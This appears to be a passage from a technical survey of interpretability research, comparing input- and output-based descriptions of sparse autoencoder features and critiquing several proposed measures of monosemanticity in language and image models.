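To find out how often this matters, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether a description based on a feature's inputs also fits its outputs, and vice versa. They used 4,160 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, along with 2,560 neurons from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1 8B. Some of the SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, and others reconstruct the output of an MLP layer. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions from top-activating examples, vocabulary projection or token change. The researchers also combined the three methods, either by giving GPT-4o mini all the raw data or by joining the three descriptions.

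In the input test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated, neutral ones. The researchers record the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and the description passes if the first five have a higher average than the neutral five. Suppose the first five sentences reach 0, 0, 4, 0 and 0, and the neutral ones all stay at 0. The description passes with an average of 0.8 against 0, although four of its five sentences failed to activate the feature. The researchers acknowledge that this pass-or-fail rule may oversimplify how features behave. Like detection scoring, the test rarely penalises a description that is too broad.

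The input test also has no fixed chance level. An SAE feature that is inactive on all ten sentences gets 0 on both sides and fails, so a random description of an SAE feature will usually fail. Llama's neurons are almost never at exactly zero, so a random description of a neuron would pass about half the time. The input scores of neurons and SAE features are therefore hard to compare.

For the output test, the researchers steer the model with the feature while it continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", by up to 25 tokens. They steer each prompt at four strengths, two positive and two negative, which gives twelve texts. They do the same with two random features. A judge, again GPT-4o mini, reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

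They chose the steering strengths by measuring how much steering changes the next-token probabilities. They aimed for KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5, where zero means no change. If a model is choosing between two equally likely tokens, raising one of them to 84% gives a divergence of about 0.25, and raising it to 95% gives about 0.5. Using the same target divergences makes the interventions comparable across features, which a fixed steering coefficient doesn't. However, the test doesn't distinguish between concepts a feature promotes and concepts it suppresses.

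Three graduate students also did the judge's task for 100 features, and a statistical test supported using the model in their place. In another check, six graduate students rated how well descriptions of 100 Gemma features fitted the features' inputs and outputs. Their ratings followed the same pattern as the automatic tests, although projection did slightly worse on outputs than expected.

### Results by method

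The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. The figures come from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who give 95% confidence intervals of ±1.3 to ±2.8 percentage points.

| Source of the description | Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | Gemma-2 2B, MLP | Llama-3.1 8B, residual stream | Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
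| Top-activating examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, raw data | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

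Among the single methods, top-activating examples did best on the input test in every column. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that the reverse holds for the output test across all models, but their figures show exceptions. For Llama's residual-stream features, descriptions from activating examples scored 71.8%, compared with 64.2% for projection, and tied with token change. For GPT-2 small's residual-stream features, the three methods scored about the same (44.1%, 42.8% and 43.4%).

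The output scores are also less impressive than they look, because a third of guesses are right. If the judge recognises the correct set in a fraction $k$ of cases and guesses in the rest, the score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{3}.$$

A score of 66.9% then means that the judge recognised the effect in about half the cases, and 49.2% means about a quarter. The 35.1% score for descriptions of Gemma's MLP features based on activating examples can't be distinguished from guessing. These descriptions may still be right, since every method scored low on these features. The researchers suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which may make their features harder to steer with.

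Describing inputs more accurately did little to improve the output score. For the Llama neurons, the researchers also tested descriptions from Transluce, a research organisation whose method generates several candidates and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations. These descriptions had the highest input score in the study, 89.8%, but an output score of 39.0%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that Paulo and colleagues had found a negative correlation in 2024 between several input-based scores and a score based on interventions.

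Combining the methods generally helped. For Gemma's residual-stream features, the best single method scored 56.6% on inputs and 56.5% on outputs, while combining all the raw data raised the scores to 66.6% and 64.9%. The Llama neurons were again an exception because projection alone gave the best output score.

Adding promoted words improves the *input* score, which is a little surprising. One reason may be that many features activate on the words they promote. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest that a longer description gives Gemini more chances to write a sentence with an activating token. A combined description of the war feature would produce sentences about bidding and sentences about battles, and only one of them would need to activate the feature. Some of the gain may therefore come from how the test works. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also call their output test fairly noisy, and they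 found that the combined and output-based descriptions depend on the wording of the instructions to GPT-4o mini.

### Comparing the two descriptions by hand

The researchers then compared the two descriptions of 100 features from Gemma-2 2B, half from MLP layers and half from the residual stream. They sorted the pairs into four groups:

| Relation | Share | Example, from activating examples | Example, from projection |
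|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | genres of storytelling, such as horror and fantasy | storytelling genres, especially horror and suspense |
| Composition: the two sides show different aspects of one role | 23% | political events and milestones | days, weeks and months |
| Abstraction: the promoted words show a broader concept | 23% | bird species and wildlife | birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different: no clear relation | 13% | notable places, organisations or events | self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

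The boundaries between these categories are not clear-cut. Many people would call the two bird descriptions similar, and birdwatching isn't obviously the broader of the two. In the "different" example, the mismatch may come from the descriptions rather than the feature. When GPT-4o mini described the same feature from its token changes, its description centred on the word "general". If the feature activates on names of organisations and offices that contain this word, such as "Attorney General", its inputs and outputs are closely related.

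With only 100 features, the 13% figure has a margin of error of about seven points either way. The researchers also considered only descriptions that had passed both tests, which probably favours features whose inputs and outputs point to the same concept. So we can't infer from these percentages how common mismatches are among SAE features in general. They do show that a mismatch often has a simple explanation, since composition was more common than having no clear relation.

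### Dead features

Sometimes researchers can examine only a feature's outputs, because the feature never activates in the text collection they search. They call such a feature dead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists dead features among the known failure modes of SAEs, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that as much as 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 SAEs are dead. A dead feature may be useless, or the collection may lack texts that would activate it.

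The researchers used the features' outputs to search for such texts. They took 1,850 features from Gemma-2 2B that Neuronpedia, a public website with data on SAE features, listed as dead. For each one, Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on descriptions from projection and token change, and the researchers made 1,450 sequences by randomly combining tokens from the top and bottom of the feature's lists. Among the residual-stream features, 62% (491) activated on at least one of these prompts, as did 9.1% (85) of the MLP features. These counts and percentages imply a total of about 1,730 features, not 1,850, so the exact shares are slightly uncertain.

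One revived feature, from layer 23, promotes words about games and players. It activated on the sentence "Player Agency: Choices and consequences, branching narratives", and steering with it made the model write about games. The words it promotes correctly predicted an activating input that a large text collection hadn't supplied.

Most of the revived features are less convincing. Only 12% activated on one of Gemini's sentences, and 73% activated on a single listed token placed directly after the marker that starts a text. This unusual input reveals little about when a feature would activate in ordinary writing. The researchers also don't report how many features would have activated on unrelated tokens. The experiment shows that "dead" often means only that nobody has found a text that activates the feature, but a feature needs more than one activating prompt to meet the input criterion.

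### Neuron descriptions in GPT-2 XL

Researchers had already noticed the gap between inputs and outputs in neurons. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between information that a neuron encodes and information that the model uses. The paper tests descriptions that Bills and colleagues generated with GPT-4 for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

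The first test covered inputs and used 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. The descriptions averaged 0.64 for precision and 0.50 for recall, so the neurons didn't activate on about a third of the strings that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions missed half of the strings that did activate them. GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to days of the week, but it was inactive on "Thursday" in one test sentence and active in another about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

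To test the outputs, Huang and colleagues chose tasks whose answers depend on the concept in the neuron's description. For example, to test whether a neuron carries a year, one can save its activation when the model runs on "The year after 2000 is", then insert that activation when the model runs on "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The actual tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital.

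They found no task in which changing a single neuron had this effect, so they swapped groups of neurons in the same layer. One group contained the neurons that best fitted the concept according to GPT-4's descriptions, another contained random neurons, and a third contained the neurons whose activations tracked the concept most closely in the test inputs. On most tasks, the neurons chosen from the descriptions did no better than random ones. On numbers, they did better than random neurons but much worse than those that tracked the concept.

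Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite this as evidence that neurons lack causal influence on the concepts in their descriptions. That is correct, but it doesn't follow that neurons with coherent inputs have unrelated outputs. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. Neurons that actually responded to the concept did influence the matching output, but only in large groups. Much of the failure may have come from GPT-4's descriptions, which were often wrong about the inputs too.

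### Groups of neurons

If single neurons are too small a unit, one can look for groups that are active together. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025), the features are such groups. The method starts with a table $A$ of activations, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximates it as a product of two smaller tables:

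$$A \approx ZY.$$

Each column of $Z$ describes one feature as a weighted combination of a few neurons. The matching row of $Y$, which has no negative entries, shows how strongly the feature activates on each token, so the method directly gives the inputs that activate the feature.

Shafran and colleagues test inputs and outputs separately. For the input test, a language model describes each feature from the texts that activate it. For the steering test, they use the same kind of description in early layers, but in later layers they write a new one from the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that output-based descriptions work better there. More than three quarters of the features responded more strongly to sentences about their concept than to neutral ones, and the features generally steered better than SAE features. But neither test requires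 a later-layer feature's two descriptions to match, so the war feature could pass the input test as "bidding" and the steering test as "war".

The study also shows that a feature's output can be broader than its input. The researchers found one feature for each day of the week and compared the neurons in each. They increased the activations of different groups of these neurons in GPT-2 Large and measured the logits of the seven day names. Increasing the neurons shared by all seven features raised every day's logit by 4.7 to 6.0. Increasing the neurons found only in the Monday feature raised the logit for "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered those for the other days by 0.1 to 1.2.

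If the two effects add up, the complete Monday feature would raise "Monday" by 7.8 and the other days by between 4.3 and 5.2. "Monday" would be at the top of its list of promoted words, followed by the rest of the week. Someone who looked at the inputs would call it a Monday feature, but someone who looked at the outputs might call it a weekday feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would probably classify it as abstraction. Part of the feature represents weekdays in general and part of it picks out one day, so nothing is wrong with it.

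### Four definitions

Whether the war feature counts as interpretable depends on how its two sides have to be related. There are at least four possible definitions:

- Joint: the inputs and outputs must show the same concept.
- Separate: the inputs must be coherent and the outputs must be coherent, but they can show different concepts.
- One-sided: it is enough for either the inputs or the outputs to be coherent.
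- Causal role: a feature's meaning is what activates it and what it changes in the model, whether or not people have a word for it.

The table applies these definitions to the war feature and to some features from earlier sections, assuming that each works as described.

| Feature | Joint | Separate | One-sided | Causal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Business competition, promotes "war" | no | probably | yes | yes |
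| Apostrophe, promotes "s" | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Position in a line of text | no | no | yes | yes |
| Responds to one concept, affects nothing | no | no | yes | no |

Bricken and colleagues come closest to the joint definition, but they require the two interpretations to be *consistent*, which is weaker than being the same. If the two had to be the same concept, only the 41 "similar" features in the manual comparison would clearly qualify, and even the apostrophe feature would fail. Consistency is a more sensible requirement, and the war feature meets it if "bidding war" counts as the link.

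People and language models can find a link between almost any two concepts. For example, someone could connect chemistry with the names of the months by pointing out that chemistry journals often appear monthly. One stricter requirement is to accept a link only if it correctly predicts an observation that wasn't used to find the link. For the war feature, the link could predict low activation in reports of actual battles, or high activation on "price" just before "war".

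Yao and colleagues use the separate definition, which lets researchers test each side without deciding what counts as a link. The war feature meets this definition, but so would a feature that activates on chemistry and promotes the names of the months. Judging each side alone can also lead to mistakes. In the war feature, the passage about a "secular struggle" looks out of place among passages about business until one knows that the feature promotes "war". A judge who saw only the inputs might reject them as incoherent or, like GPT-4o mini, write a description that ignores the odd passage.

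Many researchers follow the one-sided definition in practice, though few people defend it. Most automatic methods since Bills and colleagues' project have described features only from their inputs. Arad and colleagues divide features into input features and output features and treat each kind as meaningful in its own way. Under this definition the war feature counts as interpretable, but it can be named either "war" or "bidding". A company that chose it for the name "war" to find texts about military conflict would get business news. Someone who steered with it for the name "bidding" to get text about auctions might get battles. A description from one side is still useful to people who only need that side. Output-based descriptions also take less computation: for Gemma-2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing features from activating examples takes about 140 times as much as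 projection.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue for the causal-role definition, in which a feature's concept is "determined by the causal role of that feature in model behavior", including both what activates it and what it changes. Huang and colleagues apply a similar standard in their swapping experiments, where a neuron represents years only if changing it changes the year in the answer. The definition covers features that track a position or direct attention, even if their lists of promoted words look random. It excludes a feature that reliably responds to a concept but has no effect on the model, as in Guo and colleagues' example with two equal numbers.

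Further experiments could correct the summary of the war feature as "war in contests without fighting". The feature might also affect the tone of the text or help a later layer detect metaphors, and neither effect would appear in a list of promoted tokens.

The definition leaves open whether people can understand the feature. Every feature that affects the model has some causal role, and some of these roles may be too complicated to describe. The definition seems the most accurate of the four as a theory of what features mean, but it can't replace a criterion for interpretability. Gur-Arieh and colleagues still need a description in words for their tests, and they acknowledge that their output-based methods may struggle with features that are hard to express in tokens.

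### Features as computational primitives

Some researchers go further and define features as a network's computational primitives, meaning the variables in the algorithm it carries out. Finding them is like recovering the source code of a compiled program. On this view, the war feature would be real only if the model computes with it.

A network may not have one true set of variables. Suppose a model has to choose the article "el", "la", "los" or "las" for a Spanish noun. One could describe it as using features for masculine, feminine, singular and plural, with two active for any noun, or as using one feature for each combination of gender and number, with only one active at a time. In the first set, "feminine" activates on feminine nouns and promotes "la" and "las", while in the second, "feminine plural" activates on feminine plural nouns and promotes "las". The features in both sets have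 coherent inputs and outputs, so neither criterion shows which set the model uses.

An SAE would prefer the combinations. Let the model represent gender as $+\mathbf{g}$ or $-\mathbf{g}$ and number as $+\mathbf{n}$ or $-\mathbf{n}$, where $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{n}$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. A feminine plural noun then has the vector $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{n}$. Both sets can rebuild it perfectly:

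$$\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{n} = 1\cdot\mathbf{g} + 1\cdot\mathbf{n} = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{n}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The activations add up to 2 with separate features for gender and number, but only to √2 ≈ 1.41 with a single combined feature. The SAE's sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the combined features, even if the model computes gender and number separately.

The two descriptions can differ on new cases. If the SAE's training text contained no feminine plural nouns, the second set would have only three features, and none of them would activate on $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{n}$. The "feminine" and "plural" features would both activate and correctly predict "las". A description in terms of the model's own variables should therefore be more accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

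Features can still be useful if they aren't primitives. A researcher who checks how the model treats each of the four kinds of noun learns something reliable about those cases, much as a programmer does by testing one example of each type of input. This is weaker than knowing the algorithm, but it may be the best available for large language models. Even for small networks trained to do modular addition, researchers have had to revise their account of the algorithm more than once.

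Barez and colleagues list the relation between interpretation and truth, which they call the ontology question, among the field's open problems. The war feature illustrates the difficulty. The model might have a single variable for war as a metaphor. Or it might combine a general representation of conflict with one for business or politics, and the SAE might have merged the two because they often occur together. One could test this by increasing the general representation of conflict in a text about cooking, where the SAE had little opportunity to learn a merged feature, and checking whether the model starts to write about a "kitchen war".

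## Definitions and scores of monosemanticity

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, note that the field has no consensus on how to define or measure monosemanticity. There are at least six definitions in use:

| A feature is monosemantic if | What goes in | What is computed |
|---|---|---|
| it is active only on inputs that share one concept | inputs sorted into concepts | yes or no |
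| its top examples follow a clear pattern | strongly activating passages | a rating from 1 to 5 |
| it predicts one labelled concept | activations on labelled inputs | a classifier's change in accuracy, or how far activations separate by concept |
| an outside model gives its inputs similar embeddings | embeddings of the activating inputs | average cosine similarity |
| its inputs also share other active features | lists of active features | average overlap |
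| its output favours a few tokens | the feature's output vector and the unembedding matrix | excess kurtosis |

The first five look only at inputs and the last only at outputs, so none of them tests both of Yao and colleagues' conditions.

### One concept and no other

The strictest definition appears in Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, who credit it to Wang and colleagues. It starts by dividing the set $X$ of all inputs into $m$ concepts that don't overlap:

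$$A_i \cap A_j = \emptyset \;\text{ for } i \neq j, \qquad \bigcup_{i=1}^{m} A_i = X.$$

A neuron is monosemantic if all the inputs that activate it belong to the same $A_j$.

This definition is clear, but very few features would satisfy it, because a single stray activation is enough to fail. Even Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature fails unless one ignores its weak activations. Text also doesn't divide neatly into concepts. "The cat slept" is about an animal and is in the past tense. If the concepts are topics, a perfect past-tense feature will activate on several topics and count as polysemantic.

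Applying the definition also takes a lot of manual work, so Yan and colleagues use substitutes that they can compute for a whole model. One is decorrelation, which is one minus the cosine similarity between the model's activations for different inputs. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations are (1, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for another. Each neuron responds to one input, and the decorrelation is 1. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The decorrelation is still 1, although the second neuron now responds equally to both inputs. A rise in decorrelation therefore doesn't show that individual neurons have become more monosemantic.

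Their other substitute uses the size of a neuron's input weights and its bias. By this measure, Pythia-410M is more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B is less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B. Yan and colleagues conclude that monosemanticity has no clear relationship with model size.

### A clear pattern in the top examples

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, use a looser definition. Their SAE, RouteSAE, chooses which layer of the model to read for each input. To rate its features, they give GPT-4o a set of activating tokens with their contexts and ask for a "monosemanticity score":

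| Score | Pattern in the examples |
|---|---|
| 5 | clear, with no exceptions |
| 4 | clear, with one or two exceptions |
| 3 | clear overall, but quite a few examples don't fit |
| 2 | a broad theme without much structure |
| 1 | none |

This rubric requires GPT-4o to find the pattern itself, whereas the specificity rubric that Templeton and colleagues used starts from a description of the feature.

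Shi and colleagues keep only contexts in which the activation exceeds 15, and drop features with fewer than four such contexts. They then rate 100 of the remaining features per SAE. RouteSAE's features score above 4.4 on average, compared with roughly 3.7 to 4 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Raising the threshold leaves fewer features and increases their scores, so the averages depend on the chosen threshold. A threshold of 15 kept over 4,000 features from RouteSAE but only about 200 from one of the other designs. The averages therefore come from differently selected groups of features, and they don't measure what any of these features do at lower activations.

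The judge can also report a pattern that isn't there. GPT-4o described RouteSAE's feature 19 as responding to words such as "each", "neither", "all" and "both", with no deviating examples. But in the three contexts that Shi and colleagues print, the activating words are "next", "on" and "onto", all in phrases about moving on to something else. Either the feature also activates on words like "each" and "neither", in which case it has at least two patterns, or the explanation is wrong. In a check on 100 features, GPT-4o's scores mostly differed from human ones by less than two points, which is decent agreement on average but doesn't rule out mistakes like this one.

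### Predicting a labelled concept

Two scores from 2025 replace the judge with labelled data. As Filus and Pokuciński describe it, the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) of Härle and colleagues measures how much a classifier's performance on a concept changes when one removes or adds features. If a single feature carries the whole concept, removing it should do a lot of damage. The second score, by Fereidouni and colleagues, measures how well a feature's activations separate different concepts, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$, this is

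$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, M).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions, measured in bits, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If a feature is active on 80% of texts about sport and 20% of texts about politics, the divergence is 0.28 bits when we count only whether the feature is active.

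Both scores depend on the labels. If the same feature also activated on DNA sequences and the collection had none, the divergence would still be 0.28. Duplicate features may also be a problem for FMS, because if two features both track sport perfectly, removing one may hardly affect the classifier, even though each has a single meaning.

### Similar embeddings from an outside model

Pach and colleagues introduced the MonoSemanticity Score (MS) in 2025. It requires no labels. A separate model, called the encoder, computes embeddings of the images that activate a feature, and the score is a weighted average of the cosine similarities between those embeddings. If the images all show birds, their embeddings should be close together, so the score should be high.

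The similarity between image embeddings depends on the encoder as well as on the images. Filus and Pokuciński measured the average similarity in three encoders, using Mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. It was 0.52 for CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, 0.33 for BLIP2, which also combines images and text, and 0.07 for DINOv3, which was trained on images only. A feature that activated on photographs at random would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3. In tests on SAEs for all three models, scores were also highest with CLIP as the encoder, lower with BLIP2 and lowest with DINOv3.

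Filus and Pokuciński attribute this to anisotropy, meaning that an encoder's embeddings all point in similar directions. That is very plausible, though there are only three encoders and they differ in other ways too. In any case, scores from different encoders aren't comparable. Ranking features with a single encoder is safer, since a constant offset doesn't change the order.

All of these tests were on image models. For text, an encoder that groups passages by topic would probably give a low score to a feature for the word "within" or for the end of a line, because such a feature activates on passages on any topic.

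Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, also embed a neuron's top examples with an outside model such as CLIP. They first crop each image to the part that drives the activation, so that a shared background has less influence. They then average the embeddings into one vector per neuron, which lets users search for neurons by typing in a concept. For a neuron that responds to both dogs and cars, this average may not be close to either. Dreyer and colleagues list clarity and polysemanticity as separate things to evaluate. This makes sense because a neuron with two tight groups of examples could have the same average similarity as a neuron with no pattern.

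### Shared active features

Filus and Pokuciński's Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) uses the SAE's other features in place of an encoder. For example, a feature for bird wings should activate on images that also activate features for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic feature should activate on images that have little else in common.

The first step is to list the active features for each image. A feature counts as active if its activation is above its own average in the training data. For two images with active sets $B_i$ and $B_j$, the similarity is

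$$\mathrm{TI}(B_i, B_j) = \frac{|B_i \cap B_j|}{|B_i \cap B_j| + \alpha\,|B_i \setminus B_j| + \beta\,|B_j \setminus B_i|}.$$

The numerator counts the features the images share, and the other two terms in the denominator count the features that only one of them has. The formula comes from psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 theory of how people judge similarity. Filus and Pokuciński set $\alpha = \beta = 1$, so the similarity is the number of shared features divided by the number of features active in either image. A feature's score is the average similarity over at most 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it.

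Suppose feature 1 is active on three images, with active sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 5, 6}:

| Pair | Shared | Active in either | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| First and third | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Second and third | 1 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 1/5 = 0.2 |

Feature 1 scores (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.3. Feature 2 is active only on the first two images, so it scores 0.5. Real scores are much lower. The average in one SAE for DINOv3 was 0.084, about the score two images with 32 active features each would get if they shared five.

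The score is biased towards SAEs with few active features, because every pair of images shares at least the feature under test. A pair of images with ten active features each scores at least 1/19 ≈ 0.053, while a pair with 64 each scores at least 1/127 ≈ 0.008. Filus and Pokuciński found that TopK SAEs with ten active features scored significantly higher than those with 32 or 64. They suggest that tighter sparsity gives more concentrated features, but some of the difference must come from the higher minimum score.

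The context in which a feature activates can make its score too low or too high. A feature for the colour red activates on apples, fire engines and coats, which share few other features, so it will score low despite having one meaning. A feature that responds to both spoons and taps may score high, since both appear in kitchens. Filus and Pokuciński say their score suits natural images, where concepts tend to occur in typical surroundings. They suggest checking for misleading overlaps by also measuring how much the embeddings of the activating images vary.

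TMS was tested by comparing it with MS on individual features. With DINOv3, the least anisotropic encoder, the correlation between the two scores was above 0.75 for 16 of 18 SAEs. With CLIP, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. Some of the disagreements favour TMS. For example, one DINOv3 feature responded to islands and musical instruments, and another to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. TMS gave the first 0.12 and the second 0.05, whereas MS gave both about 0.3 and ranked the second higher.

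TMS also had a strong negative correlation with variation among the embeddings of the activating images, often −0.9 or below. This check overlaps heavily with MS, although Filus and Pokuciński call it independent. If all embeddings have length 1, their variance is exactly one minus their average cosine similarity.

They also trained a classifier on each SAE's features, removed the features most important for a class, and measured how much accuracy fell. SAEs with higher average scores lost more accuracy. When they removed four features, the accuracy loss for CLIP had a correlation of 0.86 with TMS and 0.65 with MS. For DINOv3 and BLIP2, the correlation was usually slightly higher with MS. These correlations may partly reflect sparsity. In an SAE with only ten active features per image, each feature carries more of the information, so removing one lowers accuracy more. Such SAEs also have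 a higher minimum TMS.

### Selectivity in the vocabulary

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, measure the output side. They compute the cosine similarity $s_v$ between a neuron's output weights and each token's vector in the unembedding matrix, then take the excess kurtosis of these similarities:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(s_v-\mu)^4\right]}{\sigma^4} - 3,$$

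where $\mu$ is their mean and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The value is 0 for a normal distribution and large if a few tokens stand far apart from the rest. If one token in a hundred had a similarity of 1 and all the others 0, the excess kurtosis would be 95.

Dravid and colleagues use this to study "Rosetta Neurons", pairs of neurons in independently trained models that are each other's closest match, judged by how strongly their activations correlate over about 10 million tokens. In the Pythia models, the average kurtosis of Rosetta Neurons rises with model size, while that of the other neurons stays near zero. The number of Rosetta Neurons grows more slowly than the total number of neurons, following a power law with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their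 share would fall by about 60%.

Dravid and colleagues interpret the rising kurtosis as a sign that Rosetta Neurons become more monosemantic. But kurtosis measures only how concentrated a neuron's output is, not whether the tokens it favours are related. A neuron that promotes "ice", "frozen" and "cold" has the same kurtosis as one that promotes "ice", "tax" and "Monday" if their two sets of similarity values are the same. The fourth power also removes the sign, so a neuron that suppresses a few words can score as high as one that promotes them. Dravid and colleagues call their measures proxies, suitable for relative trends across populations of neurons. Someone would still have to read the list of words to apply the output criterion to a single neuron.

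### How broad one concept can be

A feature that is active on texts about cats and dogs has one meaning if the concept is "mammal" and two if each species is a separate concept. None of the definitions resolves this, because each relies on something else to set how broad a concept is, either a list of labels, a judge's sense of a clear pattern, an encoder, or the other features in the SAE.

The problem is clearest in the strict definition. Every feature is monosemantic if one concept covers all text, while any feature that activates on two texts is polysemantic if every text is its own concept. Useful sets of concepts lie between these extremes, but the definition doesn't specify which one to use.

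Measuring sensitivity as well as specificity rules out some choices. For example, a collection might have 20 texts about cats, 20 about dogs, 20 about horses and 40 about cars, and a feature might be active on exactly the cat and dog texts.

| Concept | Active texts that are about the concept | Texts about the concept that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 20/40 = 50% | 20/20 = 100% |
| Mammal | 40/40 = 100% | 40/60 = 67% |
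| Cat or dog | 40/40 = 100% | 40/40 = 100% |
| Anything | 40/40 = 100% | 40/100 = 40% |

Specificity alone can't separate "cat or dog", "mammal" and "anything", but sensitivity shows that the last two are too broad. "Cat or dog" fits perfectly, but it may not be a single concept, since one could equally construct "cat or carburettor" for a feature that responds to cats and carburettors. Most people would accept "cat or dog" because it has a natural reading, such as "common pets", and reject "cat or carburettor".

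Automatic counts of a neuron's meanings depend on the same choice. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe everything a neuron's top examples might have in common, then splits the description into separate conditions and groups similar ones into clusters. Each cluster counts as one meaning. Depending on the layer, neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 clusters in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These figures fit the general view that most neurons are polysemantic. However, they also depend on the procedure, because the first step deliberately keeps every plausible pattern, and a clustering step that merged conditions more readily would give lower counts.

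How the model uses the feature could provide a less arbitrary answer. If later layers respond the same way whether a cat or a dog activated it, the model is treating the two as one thing at that point. If other features alongside it separate cats from dogs, the broad feature doesn't mean the model fails to distinguish them. This approach is close to Gur-Arieh and colleagues' view that a feature's concept depends on its causal role. It still doesn't establish a single correct level of detail, because larger SAEs often split a broad feature into narrower ones, and both versions may describe the same model reasonably well.

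### Words and their meanings

The second dispute concerns features that respond to a word in all its senses. Linguists call a word with several meanings, such as "bank", polysemous. A neuron that activates on both river banks and savings banks looks polysemantic, and researchers would usually attribute this to superposition. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that the neuron may just be detecting the word.

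To separate the two explanations, they compared pairs of sentences that share a word, a meaning, both or neither:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money) twice | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" (money) and "lender" | "bank" (money) and an unrelated word |

One study took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of text in which people have marked the sense of each word, and recorded the MLP neurons' activations at those words. If meaning mattered more than the word itself, two synonyms should have more similar activations than one word used in two senses. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the synonyms' activations were less similar. In Llama-2-70B, for example, the average cosine similarity was 0.076 for synonyms and 0.117 for the same word in different senses.

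Ait Hou and Hwa divide this difference by the difference between the pairs that share both and the pairs that share neither. Writing $S$ for the average similarity of each kind of pair, they get

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{same word only}} - S_{\text{same meaning only}}}{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{neither}}}.$$

If sharing a word adds $w$ to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds $m$, with no interaction, then $R = (w-m)/(w+m)$, and the word's share of the total is $(1+R)/2$. In GPT-2, $R$ falls from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.290 in the last, so the word's share falls from about 87% to 65%. We would expect this if the model first identifies the word and then computes its meaning from the context. These percentages probably overstate the word's share somewhat, because synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing.

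They then looked at published SAEs for GPT-2. For each word, they counted the features that were active on more than 30% of the sentences for at least one of its senses. They called a feature sense-blind if it was active for both senses and its average activation for the two differed by less than half a standard deviation. Depending on the layer, 18% to 32% of the active features were sense-blind. An SAE with four times as many features gave similar results.

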